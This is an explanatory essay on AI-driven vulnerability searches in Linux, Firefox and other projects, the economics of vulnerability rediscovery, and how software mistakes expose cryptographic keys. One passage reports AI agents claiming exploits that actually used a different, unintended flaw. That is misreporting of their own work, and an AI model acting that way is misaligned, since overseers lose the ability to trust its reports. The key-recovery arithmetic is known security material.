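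Stenberg has praised some AI-assisted bug reports. In January 2026 he ended curl's payments for bug reports because of a flood of worthless AI-generated ones, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026). But a few months later he said the worthless reports had vanished and the project was getting more and more really good ones, almost all written with the help of AI. Elektroniktidningen's *New problem* adds that the maintainers of several other projects, including Node.js and Vim, agreed with him.

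### OpenAI's scans of Linux and Firefox

In mid-October 2026, OpenAI used an AI model to search the latest Linux kernel for *local privilege escalations*, flaws that let an ordinary user gain control of *root*, the account that can do anything on the machine. OpenAI later released the model to selected customers as GPT-6 Cyber. An attacker must already be able to run programs on the machine to use these flaws, so they aren't enough to break in from outside.

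This kind of flaw suits automatic checking well. The test starts from an ordinary account and succeeds if it ends up as root. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s upcoming AI model built 948 working Linux root exploits* (2026) gives the figures for each stage:

- One group of AI agents (models that can use tools and work through many steps) picked out the security-relevant code that ordinary users can reach, about 7% of the kernel's more than 40 million lines.
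- A second group read this code and proposed 2,308 flaws within 12 hours.
- A third group tried to trigger each flaw on an isolated machine and succeeded with 1,724 of them, or 74.7%.
- Further agents worked on the most promising flaws, with the standard protections of a desktop Linux system switched on. They wrote 1,169 exploits that gained root and 291 demonstrations that leaked information.

Many of the exploits used the same flaws. Hardwareluxx's *GPT-6 Cyber* (2026) reports that OpenAI grouped the exploits by the patches that would fix the flaws, which left 948 distinct vulnerabilities.

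Fernholz, in *OpenAI released a new cybersecurity model. Is that enough?*, calls the 948 "potential issues", while OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* describes them as validated. OpenAI's description fits the evidence better, because each of the 948 has an exploit that worked in a test. The term "potential issues" fits the 2,308 initial proposals. But OpenAI did the validation itself, first with agents and then with its own security researchers.

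In an early run, the agents claimed 200 successful exploits, but 20 of them had reached root through an unknown flaw other than the one the agent was supposed to use. Those 20 exploits still worked, so OpenAI wouldn't have reported security holes that don't exist, but it could have blamed the wrong code or counted one flaw twice. OpenAI then added an independent check that each exploit uses the intended flaw.

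Only 3% of the 584 proposals that the agents couldn't reproduce came from the model misreading the code, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel*. This figure also comes from OpenAI, but if it is right, most of the 584 may be real flaws that are hard to trigger.

Some of the 948 flaws were already known when OpenAI finished its ten-day analysis. The kernel's developers had patched 61 and had patches waiting for another 43. People were publicly reporting or discussing 299 more, though OpenAI's own reports may account for some of those. The overlap makes the total more believable, because others had independently concluded that at least some of the flaws were real. It also means fewer than 948 were zero-days by then.

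OpenAI reported 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox. Hardwareluxx reports that Mozilla, which develops the browser, rated the flaws as severe and had fixed more than 60. ITPro's *OpenAI says its new cyber-focused AI model found thousands of Linux kernel* describes all 81 as patched. By either account, Mozilla considered most of them worth fixing, which is stronger evidence than OpenAI's own tests.

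### How 9,791 candidates became 99 reports

A trial by Microsoft and its subsidiary GitHub better shows how much sorting these searches can require. It used MDASH, a Microsoft system that combines several language models. According to The Decoder's *Microsoft pits more than 100 AI agents against each other* (2026), one group of agents looks for suspicious code and another argues for and against each finding. The system then merges duplicates and tries to trigger what remains. The argument stage partly remedies the bias that Bourzikas describes, because some agents look for reasons to reject a report.

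Wolf and Cochran (2026) report in *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* that the trial turned thousands of raw findings (9,791, according to Centrum.cz) in six open source projects into 99 private reports. Software removed duplicates and sorted the rest, and security specialists checked the results. The projects included the image-processing program ImageMagick and the web server Caddy. Each report included a proposed fix, and the projects' developers had fixed 55 of the 99 problems by 15 November.

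So only about 1% of the raw findings reached a developer. The rest were not necessarily all false alarms. If ten agents notice the same missing length check, they produce ten findings but only one report. The specialists may also have left out real bugs that were too minor to report.

For the same reason, the trial doesn't show that MDASH is much less accurate than OpenAI's system, which reproduced 75% of its candidates. One system may record every suspected vulnerability as a candidate, while another records only those that have passed internal checks, so the percentage reproduced means little unless one knows how the system selects candidates.

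### What a find costs

The Linux search cost $1,213,430 at OpenAI's prices for using its models, or about $530 per candidate, $700 per reproduced flaw and $1,280 per distinct vulnerability with a root exploit. Hacking contests have paid $20,000 to $70,000 for a single exploit of this kind. OpenAI uses these prizes to put a hypothetical value of $18.9 million to $66.3 million on the 948 vulnerabilities with root exploits. But contests pay this much because such exploits are rare, and nobody would pay the same price for all 948.

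OpenAI also tried the system on a version of the kernel, adapted from a Google contest, that has stronger protections and exposes less code to attackers. The system produced 21 root exploits for $32,936. At about $1,570 each, they cost only slightly more than those for the standard kernel, which suggests that the low cost doesn't depend on an easy target. For comparison, Google's contest had accepted 26 such exploits for previously unknown flaws in 2026.

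These figures leave out the wages of the people who built the system and reviewed its results, and the time developers spend reading reports and fixing the flaws. If a reviewer who costs $100 an hour spends a day on each exploit, the review costs more than half as much as the search.

In June 2026, the security startup depthfirst ran an AI agent on the 1.5 million lines of code in the video software FFmpeg and reported 21 previously unknown vulnerabilities, some dating from 2003, for about $1,000 of computing. AI Central (2026) contrasts this with Mythos Preview, which found a 16-year-old flaw in FFmpeg for roughly ten times as much.

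This is weak evidence that depthfirst's method is ten times cheaper. AI Central reports both figures second-hand, without explaining how they were calculated. One company might count every run, including those that found nothing, while the other counts only the final run. The flaws may also differ in severity, and some of the 21 may be useless to an attacker. A fair comparison would give both systems the same version of the code and the same budget, and have the same people check the results.

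Individuals can also afford such searches. Fernholz describes how Max Justicz, a startup founder who does security research as a hobby, pointed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at code in which he had found a bug several years earlier and asked for bugs that were as bad or worse. Two hours later the model reported a flaw that could let hackers take over servers running Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux. The project responsible for the code has since issued a patch. Justicz estimates that he spent about $5,000 finding several exploits. He would probably have spent much more if he hadn't known from his earlier find which code to search.

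### Tests with known answers

Estimating how many flaws a system misses requires knowing how many there are. Microsoft tested MDASH, its AI vulnerability scanner, on a driver (software that controls a device) that the company uses when interviewing security researchers. Microsoft had planted 21 flaws in the driver and never released the code, so the models can't have seen it in training. iTnews' *Microsoft's MDASH AI vulnerability scanner finds four critical Windows RCEs* reports that MDASH found all 21 and raised no false alarms.

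A perfect score on 21 flaws doesn't rule out a system that misses one such flaw in eight, since that system would still find all 21 with a probability of (7/8)²¹, or about 6%. These flaws were meant for job interviews, so a good candidate presumably has a chance of finding them in a few hours. Flaws that survive for 20 years in a widely used program are likely to be harder to find.

MDASH also scored 88.45% on CyberGym, a set of 1,507 real vulnerabilities from projects in Google's OSS-Fuzz. But each task is to reproduce a known vulnerability, which is easier than searching for one in code that may have none. The Decoder says Microsoft's comparison with other entries is misleading because it compares a system of agents with single models that would probably also do better with such support.

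The best known-answer test of a complete search is still DARPA's final, although the systems there used models from 2025.

### What the counts leave out

The best available check on a flaw reported in real software is whether the developers fixed it, since they know the program and gain nothing from a false alarm. Microsoft has published two more results of this kind. In May 2026 it credited MDASH with finding 16 vulnerabilities in Windows, and *Lessons from 59 Linux Kernel Bug Reports* (Zhang, 2026) describes a search of the Linux kernel with the same system.

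| Search | Flaws reported | Fixed | Date of count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft: Windows | 16 | 16 | May 2026 |
| Microsoft: Linux kernel | 59 | 38 | 11 November |
| Microsoft and GitHub: six projects | 99 | 55 | 15 November |
| OpenAI: Firefox | 81 | over 60 | early November |
| Anthropic: public list | 5,083 | 217 | 2 November |

The Windows row is the least independent because Microsoft both found the flaws and develops the software. The other rows depend on how long developers have had to fix the flaws, and Anthropic sent out reports much faster than anyone could fix the flaws they described. The smaller sets had also gone through more human checking. The table therefore gives a minimum for the number of real flaws, but it can't be used to rank the systems by accuracy.

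Developers may fix a flaw that no attacker could have used. To test whether Mythos Preview could exploit flaws, Anthropic gave it 50 known ones in Firefox's JavaScript engine, which runs the code in web pages, and five attempts at each. It produced a working exploit in 181 of 250 attempts, compared with two for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. But Anthropic had removed the browser's sandbox and other defences, and exploits against the full browser would usually need further flaws to get past the sandbox. Nobody outside the company has repeated the test.

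A model's failure to exploit a flaw doesn't prove that the flaw is harmless, because a better model may succeed even if the code hasn't changed. On ExploitGym, which tests whether models can exploit flaws they are given, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5% and its predecessor scored 32.1%.

All of these companies benefit from impressive numbers. OpenAI published its Linux results one day before it announced GPT-6 Cyber, and TechRadar compares the report to guerrilla marketing. The companies also choose which searches to publish, so they may never report a project where a model found nothing or produced only false alarms. Microsoft didn't disclose how many candidates MDASH proposed before arriving at the 16 Windows flaws.

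Selective publication can make the systems look more accurate than they are, but it can't account for the hundreds of flaws that other people have fixed. Indirect evidence suggests that the systems also missed many flaws. In June 2026, OpenAI used an earlier model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, to search for the same kind of Linux flaw and produced 24 root exploits, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI says its AI pipeline found, patched 948 Linux security flaws* (2026). The October search produced exploits for 948 flaws. The two searches may have had very different budgets, and the kernel had changed in the meantime. But unless developers added hundreds of such flaws in four months, most of the 948 were already there in June. The October search may have missed flaws too, and it left about 93% of the kernel's code unread.

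## How many vulnerabilities remain, and how often do two searchers find the same one?

Nobody knows how many vulnerabilities remain in the Linux kernel after OpenAI's two searches. Vulnerabilities are *sparse* if there are few enough that each fix brings the software noticeably closer to being safe. They are *dense* if there are so many that an attacker can always find another when one is patched.

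Spring quotes two security writers on how many vulnerabilities remain. Dan Geer believes they are scarce enough for a buyer to corner the world market in them. Bruce Schneier thinks they are plentiful but unevenly spread, so removing the easy ones still helps a great deal. Spring argues that the supply is effectively unlimited.

An intelligence agency that discovers a zero-day in a browser can use it for spying or report it to the developers. Keeping it secret is riskier if criminals are likely to find the same flaw. US officials weigh such decisions through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP). Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* points out that if rediscovery is rare enough and flaws last long enough, officials acting in good faith would rarely vote to disclose.

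Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, turns this into a formula. Disclosing a flaw leads to a patch, but it also tells attackers about the flaw, and they break into machines whose owners are slow to update. Call the cost of those break-ins C_pub. If the finder keeps quiet and nobody else finds the flaw, there is no cost. If criminals do find it, they first exploit it in secret, at a cost of C_priv, and the public wave of break-ins follows later anyway. With p as the chance of rediscovery, disclosure lowers the expected cost only if

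**p × (C_priv + C_pub) > C_pub.**

Suppose the public wave would cost $10 million and the secret phase $5 million. Disclosure then pays only if p is above two thirds. If most machines update themselves overnight, reducing the cost of the public wave to $1 million, the threshold falls to one sixth.

Rescorla also connects p to the size of the supply. If a program has 1,000 flaws and searchers will find 50 of them during its lifetime, a flaw chosen at random has a 5% chance of being among the 50. If the program has only 60 flaws, the chance is 83%. So when flaws are plentiful, hoarding is more attractive because a secret flaw will probably stay secret, and fixing flaws does little to deplete the supply.

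### Does undecidability guarantee an endless supply?

Spring uses the halting problem to argue that the supply of vulnerabilities is unlimited. He imagines a function that labels each state a program can reach as secure or vulnerable, and argues that no algorithm can compute it for all programs. Because nobody can work out in general how many states a program will go through, he treats the number as unbounded. He concludes that any modern deployed software always has more undiscovered vulnerabilities.

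This conclusion doesn't follow. The theorem rules out a general method for listing flaws, but a particular program may have few or none. A program that prints "hello" and stops has no overflow. The last-name program had one, but once its loop also stops at 20, a reader can check in a minute that it has none, even though the halting problem is still undecidable.

A finite program has a finite number of overflows to patch. The last-name program fails on infinitely many inputs, since every name longer than 20 characters breaks it, but Spring himself counts equivalent failures as one vulnerability. If a program has 500 instructions that write to arrays, at most 500 of them can write outside an array's bounds, though that may still be far too many for anyone to fix.

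Spring also describes Rice's theorem as showing that properties are "undecidable (that is, uncountable)", which confuses two ideas. A set is *countable* if its members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, with none left out. Programs are countable because one can sort them by length and then alphabetically. Any set of programs is therefore countable, including the set of programs with a reachable overflow, even though no algorithm can decide which programs are in that set.

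The same is true of the inputs that make one program overflow. They are countable, and the interleaved search described earlier would eventually list them all. Spring needs uncountability because it would mean that some vulnerabilities are missing from every possible list. Undecidability means something weaker, that no algorithm can sort all the cases correctly. (An algorithm can't always produce the list even when the set is countable. The programs without a reachable overflow are countable, but no algorithm can list exactly those programs.)

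Spring's point about the size of real systems still holds. Nobody can check every state of a browser, so a long search that finds no vulnerabilities doesn't establish that there are none. This uncertainty is enough to justify his advice to patch quickly and build networks that can withstand a break-in, even if the supply of vulnerabilities is finite.

His point about security policies also still holds. Two owners of the same program, such as the DNS server that answers strangers, can disagree about how many vulnerabilities it has and both be right. A new use can also create a vulnerability in unchanged code. If a company takes a program written for one trusted user and puts it on the web, harmless behaviour may become a security hole. The number of remaining vulnerabilities is therefore definite only for a fixed version of a program and a fixed policy.

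### Do old flaws run out?

Nobody can count the flaws that remain even in a single version of a program, but researchers can check whether people find them less often over time. Rescorla used a public vulnerability database, as it stood in May 2003, to count the flaws that came to light in each quarter after the release of four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Red Hat Linux 7.0. He fitted a straight line and an exponential curve to the counts and found no statistically significant decline for any of the four.

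Rescorla concludes only that the data can't exclude a constant rate. The fitted line sloped downwards for three of the four systems, but each had between 39 and 111 flaws, so few that the tests could easily have missed a slow decline.

Ozment and Schechter, in *Milk or Wine*, tried to answer the same question with better data. They chose OpenBSD because its developers had long made security a priority and had kept a public record of every change to the code. For each flaw reported between May 1998 and November 2005, they read through older versions to find out when it had entered the code. (Vulnerability databases often omit old versions, which makes flaws look younger than they are.)

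Of 140 vulnerabilities, 87 were already present in the version from May 1998. Reports of these old vulnerabilities fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second, a statistically significant drop. But it took at least 2.6 years to find half of them, and possibly longer, because some may still have been undiscovered when the study ended.

Ozment and Schechter also fitted seven statistical models to the intervals between reports, and only Musa's logarithmic model fitted acceptably. By its estimate, people had found 67.6% of the old flaws, which would leave about 40. That estimate deserves little weight because the model, in its usual form, has no fixed total number of flaws. Its rate of discovery falls with every find but never reaches zero.

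In the model, the expected rate of discovery also fell from one old flaw every 20 days to one every 42. If the same trend continued, finding another 87 would take about 15 years, roughly twice as long as the first 87. This resembles fuzzing, where finding further bugs takes exponentially more effort. A falling rate could therefore mean either that the supply is running out or that each remaining flaw is harder to find than the last.

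The rate of reports also depends on how hard people look, which Ozment and Schechter couldn't measure. Neuhaus and Plattner (2012), in *Software Security Economics*, found that the number of vulnerability fixes in Mozilla and the web server Tomcat changed in proportion to the number of people committing them. If searchers lose interest in old code, reports will fall even if the flaws are still there.

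The security firm Calif's index, *$ cat bugs.txt*, lists an October 2026 post about exploiting a 37-year-old bug in the OpenBSD kernel. The bug is older than OpenBSD itself, so it was probably among the flaws that remained undiscovered after Ozment and Schechter's study period.

Developers also keep adding flaws. The other 53 of the 140 entered OpenBSD after the study's starting version. In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues extended the work to 263 flaws in OpenBSD up to 2020 and 1,630 in Firefox from 2011 to 2020. They conclude that both programs became more secure with time, but today's developers don't necessarily write more secure code than their predecessors. Firefox had almost ten times as many vulnerabilities for its size as OpenBSD, although they didn't last as long on average.

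These histories include only flaws that somebody found. A flaw added in 1998 had two decades to be found before the data ended, while one added in 2019 had a year, so recent versions may look safer than they are. The evidence suggests that old flaws in unchanged code are slowly being depleted, at least in a carefully maintained system, but it doesn't show that any large program has come close to running out of flaws.

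### How long a secret flaw stays secret

Estimates of the rediscovery rate differ widely, mainly because researchers have studied different kinds of flaw. For the RAND report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, Ablon and Bogart examined about 200 zero-day exploits from 2002 to 2016. CyberScoop reports that outsiders had discovered about 5.7% of a given stockpile after one year and 40% after 14 years. The figure was 0.87% after 90 days, a common deadline for developers to fix a reported flaw.

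The vulnerabilities in the RAND sample had an average life expectancy of 6.9 years before they became public. About a quarter of the exploits lasted less than 18 months, and another quarter lasted a decade or more (The Intercept, 2017). Severe flaws didn't become public any sooner than minor ones.

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) found that 12.7% of more than 2,600 vulnerabilities reported to developers had come from at least two independent sources. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14% for Firefox and 21.9% for Android. Andy Ozment had earlier looked for Microsoft security bulletins from 2002 to 2004 that credited more than one finder, and Herr and colleagues give his result as just under 8%.

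These figures come from a revised version of the paper. The original counted some automatically generated duplicates, and repeated reports from the same person, as rediscoveries. Correcting this lowered the rates for Chrome and Firefox by about three percentage points. According to Herr and colleagues, the original abstract also suggested that rediscovery of flaws kept by the US government might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. The revised version leaves out the thought experiment about government stockpiles.

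RAND's 5.7% is a yearly rate and the 12.7% isn't, so the two can't be compared directly. People stop reporting a flaw once developers fix it, which usually leaves little time for a second report. For Chrome and Android, more than 60% of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. So someone else reported at least 6.5% of the Chrome flaws within a month, a higher share than RAND found in a year.

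One reason for the gap is that RAND studied flaws that people had turned into working exploits and kept private. Someone who spends months building an exploit has reason to choose a flaw that others are unlikely to notice. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had reported, often for a reward, in programs that many others were searching with similar tools. When a new version comes out, these searchers may all examine the same changes in the same week.

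The studies also differed in what they could observe. A browser's developers see all the duplicate reports sent to them, but RAND could learn of a rediscovery only if it became public. If another government had found the same flaw and also kept it secret, RAND would have counted the flaw as not rediscovered. Its 5.7% is therefore probably too low as an estimate of how often anyone else finds a flaw, but it may be a fair estimate of how often someone else makes a secretly held flaw public.

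If a share r of secret vulnerabilities becomes known each year, the share still secret after t years is (1 − r)ᵗ. After five years, about 75% (0.943⁵) are still secret if r is 5.7%, and about 33% (0.8⁵) if r is 20%.

| Yearly loss | Still secret after 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% | 94% | 75% | 56% |
| 13.5% | 87% | 48% | 23% |
| 20% | 80% | 33% | 11% |

The middle row uses the constant yearly rate that gives an average life of 6.9 years, which also fits the quarters that The Intercept reports reasonably well. A constant loss of 5.7% a year would give an average life of about 17 years and expose 56% of the hoard after 14 years, whereas RAND found 40%. No single yearly rate fits all of RAND's results, so the table is only a rough guide to how a hoard might shrink.

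Direct evidence about government stockpiles of vulnerabilities is scarce. Herr and colleagues mention a leak of hacking tools from the US National Security Agency (NSA) by a group called the Shadow Brokers. Others had already found one of five serious vulnerabilities in the leak in use, and the developers had patched it. That is a rate of 20%, but the sample is small, and nobody outside the agency knows how well it represented the NSA's stockpile.

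### Estimating the total from the overlap

If two searchers keep finding the same flaws, there may not be many others. Biologists use this idea to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark and release them, then check how many fish in the next catch are marked. This method, called *capture-recapture*, works for vulnerabilities if the searchers are independent and every flaw is equally easy to find.

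Suppose one searcher finds 40 flaws in a program, another finds 30, and 6 appear on both lists. The first list contains 6 of the other searcher's 30 flaws, or 20%. If those 30 are a fair sample of all the flaws, the 40 must also be about 20% of the total. The estimate is therefore

**40 × 30 / 6 = 200.**

The two searchers have found 40 + 30 − 6 = 64 different flaws, so about 136 remain. The estimate is rough because the overlap is so small. Three shared flaws instead of six would have given an estimated total of 400, and ten would have given 120.

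A larger problem is that some flaws are easier to find than others. Suppose the program has 1,000 flaws, of which 50 are easy and 950 hard. One searcher finds 20 easy flaws and 20 hard ones, and the other finds 15 of each. On average they will share 20 × 15 / 50 = 6 easy flaws and 20 × 15 / 950 ≈ 0.3 hard ones. The formula gives a total of about 190, less than a fifth of the true number. Both searchers find a much larger share of the easy flaws than of the hard ones, so their overlap mostly measures how many easy flaws there are.

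The method can also overestimate the number of flaws. If one searcher reads only the code for images and the other only the code for fonts, their lists may not overlap at all, however few flaws there are. Spring rejects the method for fuzzing because the finds of different runs aren't statistically independent. He adds that it is often unclear whether two crashes have the same cause, and a few mistakes in judging this would change the 6 a great deal.

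Rescorla's link between how many flaws remain and how often they are rediscovered also depends on people searching independently. He assumes that every remaining flaw is equally likely to be found next. When Rescorla discussed the paper on a mailing list in 2004, Thor Lancelot Simon objected that, in his own experience, the bugs he found were very much the ones others were likely to find. Rescorla conceded that the question was open and needed more study.

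If Simon is right, a program can have many flaws and still have a high rediscovery rate, because most searchers find the same few easy flaws while the hard ones last for decades. This is close to Schneier's view, and it would explain how Chrome's developers could receive duplicate reports within weeks while the average exploit in RAND's sample survived for years. It would also make fixing the easy flaws more valuable than Rescorla's model implies, because those are the ones criminals are likely to find.

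### When the searchers are AI models

AI models could raise the rediscovery rate. Thousands of people now use a handful of models trained on much of the same public code, and they can run a new model on the same famous programs the day it comes out. But a model's output is partly random, so even two runs of the same model may examine different code and find different flaws.

The best-known case is PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, a programming language that many websites use. The Hacker News reports that researchers at Wiz, Calif and OpenAI found and reported the flaws, and that the PHP project published them on 21 October 2026. According to one press account, Calif found them in August with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and Wiz found them independently a few days later with Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The faulty code was reportedly more than a decade old.

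At RAND's rate, the chance that an outsider finds a particular flaw in a given week is about 1 in 900. Two discoveries within days of each other, after ten years without a report, suggest a common cause, such as new models that had just become good enough to find the flaws. But people publish hundreds of vulnerabilities a day, so a few coincidences like this would happen by chance, and those are the ones that make the news.

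Such coincidences also happened before AI models searched for flaws. Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption library OpenSSL, went unnoticed for about two years until a Google researcher and the Finnish firm Codenomicon found it within days of each other.

Other cases suggest how much searchers' findings can overlap. By the time OpenAI finished analysing the 948 Linux flaws it had found, other people already knew of up to 43% of them. OpenAI's Codex Security reportedly identified four of six vulnerabilities that developers later fixed in the network program dnsmasq. Neither figure is a yearly rediscovery rate, and companies may be more likely to mention overlaps that make their systems look good.

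Rediscovering a secret vulnerability is different from reproducing one that has been announced. Searchlight Cyber's *Exploit brokers pay $500,000 for a WordPress RCE* (2026) describes a flaw that the firm found in the website software WordPress with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. While the firm withheld the details so that users could update, Calif and another firm, Hacktron, worked out the full attack themselves. They already knew that a flaw existed, and a patch can show where to look. Searchers have neither hint when a vulnerability's finder keeps it secret.

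If AI models raised the yearly loss to 50%, only about 3% of a hoard would still be secret after five years. Governments would then have less reason to keep flaws to themselves. But a hoarder with the same models could also find replacements more easily, as long as there were flaws left to find. The Hacker News reports that only two days after the emergency patches for PHP2Shell, PHP's developers warned of another flaw that could let attackers run code. This could be because flaws are dense, or because one dramatic discovery led many people to search the same program.

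A large overlap between the flaws that AI models find could mean that they have found nearly everything, or that they all miss the same things. If two independent searchers each find 90% of the flaws, they will share most of their finds. But two copies of one model that always make the same choices will share all of theirs, even if they have found only 40 of 1,000 flaws. Capture-recapture would then estimate a total of 40 × 40 / 40 = 40 flaws, which wrongly implies that none remain.

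A searcher that works differently can help distinguish these cases. If a fuzzer finds 20 flaws and the models found only five of them, the models have probably missed many others. Planted flaws provide a similar check. In DARPA's final, all seven AI systems missed the same nine planted flaws, and an ordinary fuzzer found two of them.

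## How do mistakes in cryptographic software expose keys?

Cryptographers try to give attackers a problem that is hard in nearly every case, not just in the worst case. Someone who wants to read an encrypted message without the key should have to solve a problem like factoring a number with hundreds of digits. But attackers have often obtained keys without solving such a problem, because of mistakes in the software that generated, used or stored them.

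### What a hardness assumption promises

A *hardness assumption* is the unproved belief that a mathematical problem has no efficient solution. RSA, a widely used scheme for encryption and digital signatures, relies on this assumption about factoring. The owner of an RSA key picks two large primes at random, keeps them secret and publishes their product, the *modulus*. Anyone can use the modulus to encrypt a message to the owner or to check the owner's signature. As far as anyone knows, decrypting and signing require the two primes.

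A modulus as small as 10403 is easy to factor. Dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on succeeds at the 26th prime, 101, leaving 103 as the other factor. But many websites in 2012 had moduli of 1,024 bits, or about 308 digits, and there are about 10¹⁵¹ primes of the right size to try. Cleverer methods exist, but factoring even one such number is still hard, as Windows on Theory's *Factoring RSA Moduli. Part I* (2012) points out.

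Other schemes rely on the *discrete logarithm* problem. If we raise 3 to the powers 1 through 6 and keep only the remainders after division by 7, we get 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, 1. The problem is to find the exponent from the remainder, for example to work out that 6 came from 3³. With numbers of hundreds of digits, a computer can calculate the remainder from the exponent in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to find the exponent from the remainder.

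These assumptions protect a system only if its keys are random and stay secret, and its code is correct. Any of these conditions can fail even if factoring and discrete logarithms remain hard.

### Two keys with a prime in common

Suppose two routers have the moduli 10403 and 10807, and imagine that both numbers are too large to factor. An attacker can still compute their greatest common divisor with Euclid's algorithm, which repeatedly divides and keeps the remainder:

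- 10807 divided by 10403 leaves 404.
- 10403 divided by 404 leaves 303.
- 404 divided by 303 leaves 101.
- 303 divided by 101 leaves 0.

The last nonzero remainder, 101, divides both moduli. Dividing each modulus by 101 gives 10403 = 101 × 103 and 10807 = 101 × 107, so the attacker can compute both private keys. For two 1,024-bit moduli, the algorithm needs fewer than 1,500 divisions, which take a fraction of a second.

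Two routers that chose their primes at random would practically never pick the same one. But a router may generate its key the first time someone switches it on, before it has collected enough unpredictable data, such as the exact timing of network traffic. Two routers of the same model can then start from the same internal state and choose the same first prime. If a network packet arrives at one of them before it picks the second prime, the second primes will differ. (If nothing arrives, the routers end up with identical keys, and the owner of one can impersonate the other.)

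In *Mining Your Ps and Qs*, Heninger, Durumeric and colleagues (2012) measured how often devices share keys by scanning the whole internet from 25 rented machines in less than a day. They found 29 million hosts accepting connections on the port for encrypted web pages (HTTPS) and 23 million on the port for remote logins (SSH). Of the certificates for TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, 0.75% shared keys because the devices had too little randomness. The researchers suspected that another 1.70% came from the same faulty software.

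In *Ron was wrong, Whit is right*, Lenstra, Hughes and colleagues (2012) collected public keys from the web and found that two in every thousand RSA moduli offered no security. Panteltje's newsgroup post *Interesting paper* (2012) quotes a more detailed count from their paper, in which more than 12,500 of 4.7 million distinct 1,024-bit moduli shared a prime factor. Checking these moduli pair by pair would take about 11 trillion calculations. It is much faster to multiply all the moduli together and look for factors that each one shares with the product of the rest.

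*Weak Keys Remain Widespread in Network Devices* reports that the groups had together computed the private keys of 0.5% of HTTPS hosts. *Factoring RSA Keys in the IoT Era* notes that the large majority of the broken keys came from devices such as routers, modems and firewalls, rather than important websites. Only two were on certificates that browsers would normally trust, and both had expired.

After the disclosure, developers patched the Linux kernel so that it collected randomness sooner after start-up. But when Hastings and colleagues repeated the work in 2016, they could still factor 313,000 of 81 million distinct keys, and new devices from companies such as Huawei and D-Link had the flaw. The security company Bitsight later found a steep decline. In random samples of 10 million keys, the number that shared a prime fell from over 20,000 in 2015 to just over 1,200 in 2021, according to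 Bitsight's *The Impact of Flawed Pseudorandom Number Generators in Network Devices*. (A shared prime shows up only if both keys are in the sample, so a larger sample tends to reveal a larger share of weak keys. Bitsight avoided this problem by using samples of the same size.)

Lenstra and colleagues concluded that RSA is significantly riskier than schemes such as DSA, whose keys contain one secret instead of two. If two DSA users draw the same secret, only those two can exploit it, whereas a shared RSA prime exposes both keys to everyone. But Heninger and colleagues also recovered the DSA private keys of 1.03% of SSH hosts, because DSA needs good randomness for every signature as well as for the key.

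### One signing number used twice

Each time DSA signs a message, it picks a new random number k, called a *nonce*. The signer must keep k secret and never use it for another message. From k alone, the signer computes a number r, in such a way that getting back from r to k would require a discrete logarithm. The second half of the signature is

**s = (h + r × d) / k modulo n,**

where h is the hash of the message, d is the private key and n is a public prime number. "Modulo n" means that only the remainder after division by n counts. Anyone who receives the message knows h, r, s and n, but that gives one equation with two unknowns, k and d.

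If the signer uses the same k for a second message, r is also the same, so anyone comparing the signatures will notice. There are now two equations for the two unknowns:

s₁ × k = h₁ + r × d
s₂ × k = h₂ + r × d

Subtracting the second from the first removes d, which leaves

**k = (h₁ − h₂) / (s₁ − s₂) and then d = (s₁ × k − h₁) / r, both modulo n.**

In a small example, n = 23 and two signatures both have r = 10. The first has h₁ = 3 and s₁ = 10, and the second has h₂ = 12 and s₂ = 21. Then h₁ − h₂ = −9, which is 14 modulo 23, and s₁ − s₂ = −11, which is 12. So k = 14/12 = 7/6. Dividing by 6 modulo 23 is the same as multiplying by 4, because 6 × 4 = 24 leaves a remainder of 1. This gives k = 7 × 4 = 28, which is 5 modulo 23.

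The private key d is therefore (10 × 5 − 3)/10 = 47/10 modulo 23. Since 47 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 23, d is the number that gives 1 modulo 23 when multiplied by 10. That number is 7, because 10 × 7 = 70 = 3 × 23 + 1. In real signatures n often has 77 digits, but the calculation has the same few steps and doesn't involve a discrete logarithm.

The best-known victim is Sony, which signed software for its PlayStation 3 console with the same nonce every time. In 2010 a group of hackers showed that this was enough to compute the signing key. Many programs now avoid the problem by computing k from the private key and the message with a hash function, so that different messages get different nonces even on a device with no good source of randomness. (Repetition isn't the only danger. If a few bits of each nonce leak, for example through the time that signing takes, an attacker with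 enough signatures can also recover the key.)

### Debian, ROCA and Heartbleed

Three other well-known failures affected far more people. In May 2008, it became public that Debian, a version of Linux, had been generating predictable keys. Two years earlier, a maintainer had removed some code from Debian's copy of the encryption library OpenSSL because an analysis tool had issued a warning about it. That code fed unpredictable data into the random number generator. Without it, the only input that varied was the number the operating system assigns to each running program, which had at most 32,768 values. An attacker could therefore generate every possible key of a given type and size in advance and look up a victim's key in the list.

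ROCA, a 2017 flaw in a software library for security chips, also made keys less random, although the chips' random number generators worked. To find primes quickly on a slow chip, the library built them with a formula that could produce only a tiny fraction of all primes of the right size. Help Net Security's *Why cryptography is much harder than software engineers think* says this probably seemed like a reasonable engineering decision. Researchers who worked out the formula could use it to speed up factoring. They estimated that factoring an affected 2,048-bit key would take at most about 100 years on one processor core, or about five weeks on 1,000 cores. Ordinary 2,048-bit keys are far too hard to factor. Estonia had to replace the keys on hundreds of thousands of identity cards.

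The Heartbleed bug, disclosed in 2014, exposed keys because OpenSSL was missing a length check. OpenSSL lets one computer check that another is still connected by sending it a short message to repeat. The sender also states how long the message is, but OpenSSL didn't compare the stated length with the real one. A sender could therefore transmit one character, claim to have sent 64,000, and receive whatever was next to it in the server's memory. This was the same mistake as in the last-name program, except that OpenSSL read past the end of the data instead of writing past it. The memory could contain passwords or the server's private key, so a key could leak even if it had been generated perfectly.

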